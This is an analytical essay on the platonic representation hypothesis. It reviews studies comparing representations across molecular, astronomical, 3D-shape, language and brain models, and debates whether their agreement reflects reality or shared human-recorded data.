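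The models could agree without learning much chemistry, because their inputs are almost redundant. A SMILES string contains nearly the same information as a drawing of the bonds, and QM9's molecules are close to their most stable shapes, so the string largely determines the positions of the atoms. Much of the agreement could also come from composition. If both models group together molecules with two nitrogen atoms, they'll share neighbours without representing any deeper chemistry. Comparing each model with a simple count of the atoms of each element would show how much of the agreement composition doesn't explain.

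When given SMILES strings, the general language models aligned with the interatomic potentials about as closely as specialised string models did. This is close to the test critics ask for, because the language models were trained on internet text and the potentials on quantum simulations, with no web source in common. But the language models' input was chemical notation rather than prose. Similar molecules often have similar strings, so this comparison also needs an untrained baseline.

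### Galaxies in images and spectra

Astronomers record the same galaxies with instruments that work in different ways, which provides matched items without captions. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, used this to test 11 families of models without training them further on galaxies. Most were general image models, including CLIP, DINOv3 and masked autoencoders. Two were specialists: AstroPT, which had learned from images of galaxies, and Specformer, which had learned from spectra. (A spectrum records how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength.)

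The study compared optical images from the Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC) in Hawaii with three other records of the same galaxies. It used the mutual nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 10 and a chance correction similar to EPFL's.

| Compared with HSC images | Galaxies | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope | 1,670 | 0.6% | 7.0–15.9% |
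| Optical images from the Legacy Survey | 102,000 | 0.01% | 0.6–3.8% |
| Spectra from the DESI instrument | 18,600 | 0.05% | 0.5–1.4% |

The Legacy Survey scores are lower than the infrared scores, even though the Legacy images resemble HSC's more closely, because the Legacy gallery is about 60 times larger. Each comparison used a single model for both sets of images, so it tests whether that model recognises the same galaxy through two telescopes and does not compare separately trained models.

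Only the comparison between Specformer, which processed the spectra, and the image models, which processed the images, involves two separate training sets. The overlap was small, but about 9 to 26 times what chance would produce. Several of the image models had learned only from ImageNet, which has no galaxy category. These models share practically no training items or sources with Specformer, and web users' habits cannot have determined which galaxies have similar spectra. Specformer's training needs checking, however, because Borrell and colleagues say that it learned only from spectra, but their list of models describes its training as contrastive. If that means training against matching galaxy images, as in the larger project from which Specformer comes, the separation would be much weaker.

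They attribute the agreement to shared physical content, since spectra and images have almost no low-level statistics in common. This goes too far, because the three colour channels of an HSC image record the galaxy's light through three filters, which makes the overall colour a coarse summary of the spectrum. A network that represents little more than colour could therefore agree with Specformer to some degree. Such agreement would still come from the galaxies and not from common training data, but it wouldn't require much knowledge of astrophysics.

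#### Agreement and physical accuracy

Borrell and colleagues also tested whether models that represent more physics agree more. They used a linear formula to predict three properties of 45,000 galaxies from each model's vectors: redshift (a measure of distance), stellar mass, and the rate of star formation relative to mass. Larger models generally allowed better predictions. General models did about as well as AstroPT, so this performance did not require training on galaxy images.

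Within model families, models with better predictions also shared more neighbours with Specformer. The fitted slope was 4.5, so a 0.1 increase in R² went with about 0.45 percentage points more overlap. Recalculating the slope from the scores in the paper's tables gives the same value, but shows that it depends mainly on PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose largest version had poor predictions and low overlap. Without the three PaliGemma models, the slope falls to about 1.5 and is no longer statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.13). The evidence that agreement between images and spectra grows with physical accuracy is therefore weaker than the evidence that they agree at all.

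To see what the agreement depends on, they took the vectors from 21 pairs of image models and removed the directions that predicted the three properties. Neighbour overlap on HSC images fell by 7% on average, while removing the same number of random directions raised it by 7%. The physical properties therefore contribute to the overlap, but most of it remained without them. The models may also agree on a galaxy's apparent size, its viewing angle, or properties that nobody tested.

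The smaller DINOv3 models learned to imitate the largest one. From the smallest of these students to the largest, overlap with the teacher on Webb images rose from 27.8% to 40.5%, while average overlap with other families fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. Their physical predictions did not get worse with size. A shared teacher can evidently make models more alike without bringing them closer to independently trained ones. The researchers left DINOv3 out of their later tests after finding that it went against the trend. Neighbour overlap rose with model size in 60 of 96 comparisons across all families, and in 51 of 69 without DINOv3.

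Astronomical data are also affected by selection. Distant galaxies look faint, so surveys mainly detect the massive ones. Mass therefore rises with distance more in the catalogue than in the universe, and a model can match the catalogue without matching the universe. In every model, Borrell and colleagues found this relation between mass and distance in the angle between the directions that predict them. The formula was fitted to the biased catalogue, so the relation may come from the fit rather than the models.

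### Three-dimensional shapes and text

The scientific comparisons show that agreement can arise without web data, but hardly any involve ordinary language. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Hadgi, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with encoders of three-dimensional shapes. Each encoder turns a point cloud, a set of points on an object's surface, into a vector. The researchers trained three encoders without any text on Objaverse, a collection of over 800,000 digital objects.

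They then used 30,000 objects with known captions to fit a conversion from one model's vectors to the other's, and tested whether the conversion could match another 500 objects to their captions. Random matching would get 0.2% right. The table gives results for PointBERT, one of the three encoders, and for OpenShape, which had learned from shapes, images and text together.

| Shape encoder and conversion | CLIP's text network | RoBERTa | BERT |
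|---|---|---|---|
| PointBERT, all dimensions | 15.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| PointBERT, 50 selected dimensions | 30.8% | 23.2% | 15.6% |
| OpenShape, 50 selected dimensions | 67.6% | 55.2% | 45.0% |

The 50 dimensions are those in which the shape and text vectors of the 30,000 known pairs correlate most strongly. Restricting the conversion to these dimensions roughly doubled or tripled PointBERT's accuracy, so the two kinds of model share some structure, but only in a small part of their spaces. Hadgi and colleagues conclude that shape encoders trained without text align only very weakly with language models.

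Objaverse shares no items with a text corpus, and it probably shares fewer sources with one than a collection of web photographs does. People's interests still strongly influence what both datasets contain, because Objaverse consists of objects that somebody found worth modelling, such as chairs, swords and cartoon characters. If common pages were the main reason image and language models agree, we would expect this kind of drop in agreement.

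But the drop has other possible causes. The shape encoders learned from 800,000 objects, while DINOv2 learned from 142 million images. A shape also leaves out much of what a caption mentions. For example, a tennis ball and an orange are nearly the same set of points. A program wrote the captions from pictures of the objects, so they may describe colours and materials that the encoder can't recover. A fairer test would train an image model on pictures of the same objects and compare both with the same language model. If the image model did much better, shared web pages could not explain the difference, because both training sets would come from the same objects.

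When all dimensions were used, PointBERT matched CLIP's text network about twice as well as it matched RoBERTa. PointBERT was not trained on the images used to train CLIP's text network, so the result suggests that visual knowledge in a text model can raise its agreement even with a model trained on none of the same images.

### Human brains

Brains do not learn from web crawls, so they offer another comparison. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared models with brain scans. In 22 of them, researchers gave people and models the same material, fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the model's vectors, and tested it on new material. The review supports the hypothesis overall, but its evidence on scale is mixed. Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better, but one found that this advantage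 shrank or reversed after a comparison with untrained models of the same size. Another found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, did nearly as well as models trained on billions, which is evidence against the need for a web-sized corpus. Shared selection remains, however, because the volunteers listened to podcasts or *The Little Prince*, read *Harry Potter*, watched films and looked at photographs. Some of the texts were probably in the models' training data too, and the volunteers had grown up with much of the culture that the web records.

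### Why a clean test is hard to build

None of these studies compares a vision model trained on unselected recordings with a language model trained on text from a separate source. Cameras worn on the head, mounted on cars or fixed to buildings would record without anyone choosing what is worth photographing. Some selection would remain, since the wearer of a camera still decides where to go and what to look at, but it would differ from the selection behind web photographs.

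Such recordings contain little variety for their size. At one frame per second, matching the number of images in DINOv2's training set would take about four and a half years of continuous filming, and most frames would show the same rooms and roads. A vision model trained on them might agree less with language models simply because its training data lacked many things that text describes, such as giraffes.

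Text from separate sources is no easier to find. Most text in large corpora comes from the web, and the rest is skewed in other ways. Old books predate most of today's objects, and private letters are scarce and rarely describe what both writer and reader take for granted. The brain studies suggest that a smaller corpus might be enough, but a language model that predicts brain activity after training on 100 million words won't necessarily have representations that match an image model's.

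The test items also need to come from a source separate from the training data. Photographs from Wikipedia would favour the models trained on the web. Random frames from a worn camera would be fairer, but somebody has to describe them, and that person will leave out things that seem unimportant, mentioning a dog but not the skirting board behind it. Asking several people to independently describe everything visible in each frame would reduce this bias but not remove it.

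Even with good data, replacing the web photographs would also change their quality and variety. One way to allow for this is to train two image models, one on web photographs and one on worn-camera footage, and two language models, one on web text and one on text that was never online. All four pairs then get the same test. Suppose they produced these (invented) scores:

| | Web text | Offline text |
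|---|---|---|
| Web photographs | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Worn-camera footage | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Web photographs give better agreement with either kind of text, perhaps because they show more kinds of things. Their advantage is 0.05 with web text and 0.03 with offline text. The difference of 0.02 is an estimate of what the two web datasets gain from having the web in common. This estimate assumes that the effects of better photographs and better text add together, which may not hold for a neighbour score. It also doesn't separate the effect of overlapping sources from the effect of shared selection.

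## The conceptual dispute: rival explanation or part of the claim

Suppose someone trained the four pairs of models on web and offline data and found that a common source does raise agreement. Critics would subtract the increase as an artefact. Defenders of the platonic representation hypothesis could argue that it should count, since the web is a record of the world and models have to learn about the world from some record. The experiment would not settle whether agreement due to shared data is evidence for the hypothesis.

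### Shared data as a route to the world

Isola's remark to Quanta Magazine that vision and language models align because "they're both shadows of the same world" already contains the defenders' reply. In MIT's *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*, he says that language, images and sound let one infer "some kind of causal reality" behind them, and that models trained on all of them "should converge on that world model". On this view, a photograph of a lighthouse and a paragraph about it agree because the lighthouse exists, and the web page that holds both only delivers them to the models. Similarly, two astronomers who share a telescope usually agree about the moon because they are both looking at it. But a scratch on the lens could also make them agree, so the reply works only as far as the web records the world without a common distortion.

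Defenders of the hypothesis can argue that web data mostly reflects the world. Millions of people with different interests publish on the web, and a model that has to predict all of their output gains less from learning any one person's quirks than from learning what the material has in common, most obviously the world it records. Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. Physicists also learn from the same textbooks, and few people conclude that they agree only about textbooks. But physicists can check a textbook against a new measurement, whereas a model in training usually has only its training data. Habits that nearly everyone shares also don't average out, however many people publish.

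Some evidence suggests that human descriptions carry information about the world beyond what people chose to photograph. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews a study by Murugaboopathy and colleagues that compared Landsat satellite images of neighbourhoods with descriptions that a language model produced from memory. After a fitted alignment, the image and text vectors had a median cosine similarity of about 0.60. Adding the text to the images also raised the R² of poverty predictions from about 0.63 to 0.77. Satellite images cover dull streets as well as famous ones, so people's choices about what to photograph are a poor explanation for these results. The similarity of 0.60 is harder to interpret, because the alignment method finds the directions in which the two sets of vectors agree most, and the review doesn't report the similarity expected by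 chance.

The same review describes a study of smell by Kumar and colleagues, in which a classifier used only chemical properties to predict which kinds of words people use for an odour. It scored about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The vocabulary of smell therefore follows chemistry to a fair degree, even though it describes a human reaction.

Huh and colleagues attach a condition to their hypothesis. They expect models to make fewer false statements as they grow if future training data are "a sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements", and they add that this may not happen. Diverse data would help because one source can record what another omits. Lossless data would preserve all the information about an event, which a caption doesn't do. Koepke and colleagues propose measuring the loss by describing an image in fewer than a thousand words, rebuilding it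 from that text alone, and checking how much of the image survives. As long as web data don't meet the condition, the defenders' reply works better as a forecast about broader data than as an explanation of the agreement measured so far.

### A model of what people record

The critics' strongest argument starts from the same facts. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* points out that large language and vision models both depend on the internet, which made existing writing and pictures available in machine-readable form. A related essay, *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, describes language models as swimming in "the ocean of human-produced text" and not in the world the text draws on. If this is right, larger models and more data produce better and better models of human documentation, meaning what people photograph, describe and keep.

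*The Cave Allegory Revisited* adapts Plato's image to make a similar point. It compares GPT to a blind oracle in a deeper cave, who can't see the shadows and only hears the prisoners talk about them, and it describes how much the oracle still learns as remarkable. Huh and colleagues also allow for this indirect route. The diagram of their hypothesis includes a dotted arrow from the image to the text, because a description can come from an earlier measurement instead of directly from the world. That measurement is often what a person saw. People also decide where to point the camera, so human perception and interest can shape both the images and the text before any model receives them.

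Ramidi and Scharp accept that models agree but dispute what the agreement is about. They distinguish five claims: that representations share a structure, that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is growing, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They defend the first claim, reject the last, and take no position on the other three.

Ramidi and Scharp's main example is the dragon. In English text, the vector for "dragon" lies near those for "serpent" and "monster". In Portuguese, "dragão" lies near "serpente" and "monstro", and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters. The structure is the same each time, but there are no dragons to explain it. Ramidi and Scharp overstate the problem when they conclude that the 2024 framework can't model such a case, because Huh and colleagues let an "event" be any variable that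 indexes observations. A drawing of a dragon and a sentence about one can then be two records of one event. But on this interpretation, the models converge on what people draw and write.

Ramidi and Scharp also reject a stronger claim than the hypothesis requires. Huh and colleagues define their statistical model as a joint distribution over events, and a model could correctly represent how often dogs run on lawns without representing anything fundamental. Ramidi and Scharp leave open the claim that the shared structure is accurate, which comes closer to this definition.

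Their second argument concerns qualities that depend on the observer. If you warm one hand, cool the other, and then put both in water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Words such as "hot" therefore describe people as well as water. The match between colours in pixels and in words likewise depends partly on human perception. Human perception is also part of the world, as a defender of the hypothesis can answer, but models that agree about it have not necessarily found a structure that any intelligent observer would find.

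Comparisons with people and macaques do not settle the dispute. According to Ramidi and Scharp's review, Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million judgements about which of several objects is the odd one out, made by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. The models organised the 1,854 objects much as people did, which could be because the models learned from human documentation or because people and models both learned about the objects themselves. The review also describes a study in which Cichy and colleagues found that human brain signals and recordings from macaque visual cortex gave partly matching similarities for 92 pictures of objects. Macaques don't share human culture, so culture can't fully explain this match. But humans and macaques have similar visual systems, so shared biology is a third possible explanation, alongside shared documentation and the objects themselves.

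### Efros and the overlapping worlds of pictures and text

Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, advised three of the four people who proposed the hypothesis. "I think they're wrong, but that's what science is about," he told Quanta Magazine. His main objection is to the Wikipedia test, not to the models' shared data. He argues that the test used pictures and captions chosen to carry nearly the same information, whereas most data contains things that another medium can't fully convey, which is why people visit art museums "instead of just reading the catalog".

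He had a similar interest before the hypothesis appeared. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computing Pioneer Helping AI See* (2023), he said that many people were working on AI with language and that he wanted to study "the wholly visual patterns that are left behind". One of his research questions was what makes Paris look like Paris. Much of what makes an ordinary street look Parisian is never named, unlike landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower.

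Isola replied in Quanta Magazine that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals" and that studying how models differ "somehow has less explanatory power". Looking for universals is a reasonable research strategy, but researchers who weigh evidence this way, treating agreement as a discovery and disagreement as less interesting, will overestimate how much models agree. The two men are also partly answering different questions, since models can share real universals and still differ in much of what they represent.

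Koepke and colleagues replace Plato's single reality with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the perceptual world of an animal. A tick senses heat and a bat senses echoes, so their worlds may barely overlap. Koepke and colleagues argue that vision and language models differ in a similar way. Their measurements within and across categories suggest that the models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. On this view, a score that compares the two measures how well one model's representation translates into the other's, and it can rise without both models approaching a common form.

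The *Umwelt* analogy fits the disagreement between models better than the agreement. A tick and a bat sense the world with different organs, and neither arranged the other's surroundings. But people produce both web photographs and web text, so a vision model and a language model are more like one person's photo album and diary than like two species. The analogy explains why the models overlap only partly, but not whether the overlap comes from the world or from the people who recorded it.

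### What people leave out of text and pictures

People rarely write down what their readers take for granted. A novel may mention that a door slammed, but rarely that it stayed on its hinges. As a result, how often texts mention something can differ from how often it happens, which language researchers call reporting bias.

Agreement between language and vision models rose at first as Koepke and colleagues lengthened the captions, so the shortest captions evidently omitted visual information that affected the measured agreement. This doesn't show that writers prefer to mention unusual things. Testing that would require a comparison such as how often texts call sheep black against the share of black sheep in real flocks, and neither Huh and colleagues nor Koepke and colleagues made one.

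Image collections are selective too. People upload pictures for a purpose, such as selling a house or showing off a holiday, and they decide what to leave out of the frame. Comparing their pictures with ones taken in the same places by a camera on a timer would show how far these choices distort the record.

These biases can make text and images more alike or less alike. Writers and photographers often choose the same subjects, such as weddings, famous buildings and storms. The two models therefore learn about similar sets of things, and each thing appears alongside similar others in both text and images.

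Once a subject is chosen, text and images have different biases. A writer can mention a sheep without giving its colour, but a colour photograph shows it. Text therefore omits ordinary properties that images keep. A model trained on the text may link sheep with black more strongly than an image model does, much as the writers in the banana and lime example reversed a relation that held in the market.

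If both effects are present, shared selection should raise agreement about broad subjects while reporting bias lowers agreement about ordinary details. Koepke and colleagues found a pattern much like this. But the same pattern would appear if both models learned about the world from records that preserve different details, so by itself it supports neither side. A low score on details is weak evidence against shared data, because the records can cause the disagreement.

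### Could any result count against the hypothesis?

Gyges, in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, restates the hypothesis as the claim that networks represent reality "as it actually is, instead of for any other reason". On this reading, shared data is a rival explanation for convergence. Defenders reply that shared data is part of how models converge on reality. That reply is legitimate up to a point, but taken far enough, it means no result could count against the hypothesis. Defenders could attribute any agreement between two models to a shared reality, because any data the models share is part of reality, and attribute any disagreement to data that was not diverse or lossless enough.

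A footnote in the 2024 paper comes close to the first half of this argument. Huh and colleagues note that some scholars think Plato's allegory rejects any notion of a true world state. In that case, they suggest, the joint distribution of the observations' indices could be the platonic reality. If someone deleted every picture and every mention of a dog on a lawn from an archive, an image model and a language model trained on it would both learn that dogs avoid lawns, and by this definition they would have converged on reality. But the footnote offers this definition as only one interpretation, and elsewhere the paper refers to "the actual world outside the cave", which the doctored archive would misrepresent.

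The circularity affects only the claim that models agree about reality. Measurements can still show whether models agree at all and whether they agree more as they improve. To make the claim about reality testable, its defenders must establish facts about the world from measurements outside the training data, and set a standard for how diverse and lossless that data must be, before they see an agreement score. The image-to-text-to-image test could supply part of that standard, because it measures loss without using the agreement score.

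Critics can make the same mistake by defining "human documentation" so broadly that no agreement could ever count as agreement about reality. Every dataset comes from people or from instruments that people built. Ramidi and Scharp's suggestion that the shared structure may come from human conditions on Earth is especially open to this problem, since all our data comes from people who live there. The comparison of galaxy images with spectra helps a little, because people built the telescopes but had no influence on the galaxies. The shared-data objection is informative where people could have recorded the same world differently.

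### Facts that the web distorts

Volcanoes are a possible test case. Eruptions are newsworthy and photogenic, so both text and photographs probably exaggerate how often volcanoes erupt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical volcano is erupting 3% of the time but is shown or described as erupting in 60% of the pictures and descriptions on the web. The two accounts then lead to different predictions.

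| What the experimenter does | If models converge on the world | If models converge on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Trains larger models on the same web data | Both models' estimates approach 3% | Both estimates approach 60% |
| Gives the image model footage from fixed cameras, and leaves the language model as it is | Agreement holds, because both estimates were already near 3% | The image model's estimate falls and the two models disagree |
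| Tests a fact that text distorts but photographs don't | The models agree on the true rate | The models disagree |

Huh and colleagues themselves expect that the biases of larger models trained on the same data will come to match those of the data, which is closer to the critics' prediction of 60%. They also expect larger models to make fewer false statements. The two expectations are compatible where the record is right, but where it is wrong, a model that reproduces it will also be wrong about the world.

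Defenders can reasonably reply that the web also contains geology pages explaining that most volcanoes are quiet most of the time. A language model trained to predict both the news and these pages may do best by representing how volcanoes behave separately from what reporters cover. It could then represent the true eruption rate even though most of its training text suggests a different one. An image-only model has no such pages to learn from, so it is the harder case for the hypothesis.

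A simple calculation could show how far a model leans towards the world. For each fact *i*, let *w* be the true rate, *r* the rate in the training record and *e* the model's estimate. The estimate could come from the probabilities that a language model gives to different continuations, or from how often an image model paints smoke above a volcano whose summit is hidden. Over many facts, the best-fitting weight on the world is

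$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_i (e_i - r_i)(w_i - r_i)}{\sum_i (w_i - r_i)^2}$$

A λ of 0 means the estimates follow the record, and a λ of 1 means they follow the world. If a model estimated the eruption rate at 49%, λ for that fact alone would be (49 − 60)/(3 − 60), or about 0.19. Facts that the record gets right add nothing to either sum, so ordinary accuracy tests can't replace this one.

The method is more practical than training models on separate sources because it works on models that share all their sources. It needs only facts on which the common record is measurably wrong. If λ rose with model size in both image and language models while the data stayed the same, shared data could not easily explain the trend. If λ stayed near zero while the models' agreement rose, the models would be converging on the record.

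Shared data and real structure may well both contribute, which would put λ somewhere in between. If so, λ should depend on how people come to record a fact. Nobody decides whether neighbouring pixels should have similar colours, and a photograph of a birthday party includes the wallpaper whether or not anyone cares about it. The record of facts like these should stay close to the world, so the models should be right about them. The models should lean furthest towards the record on facts that people write down or photograph one at a time because each is remarkable.
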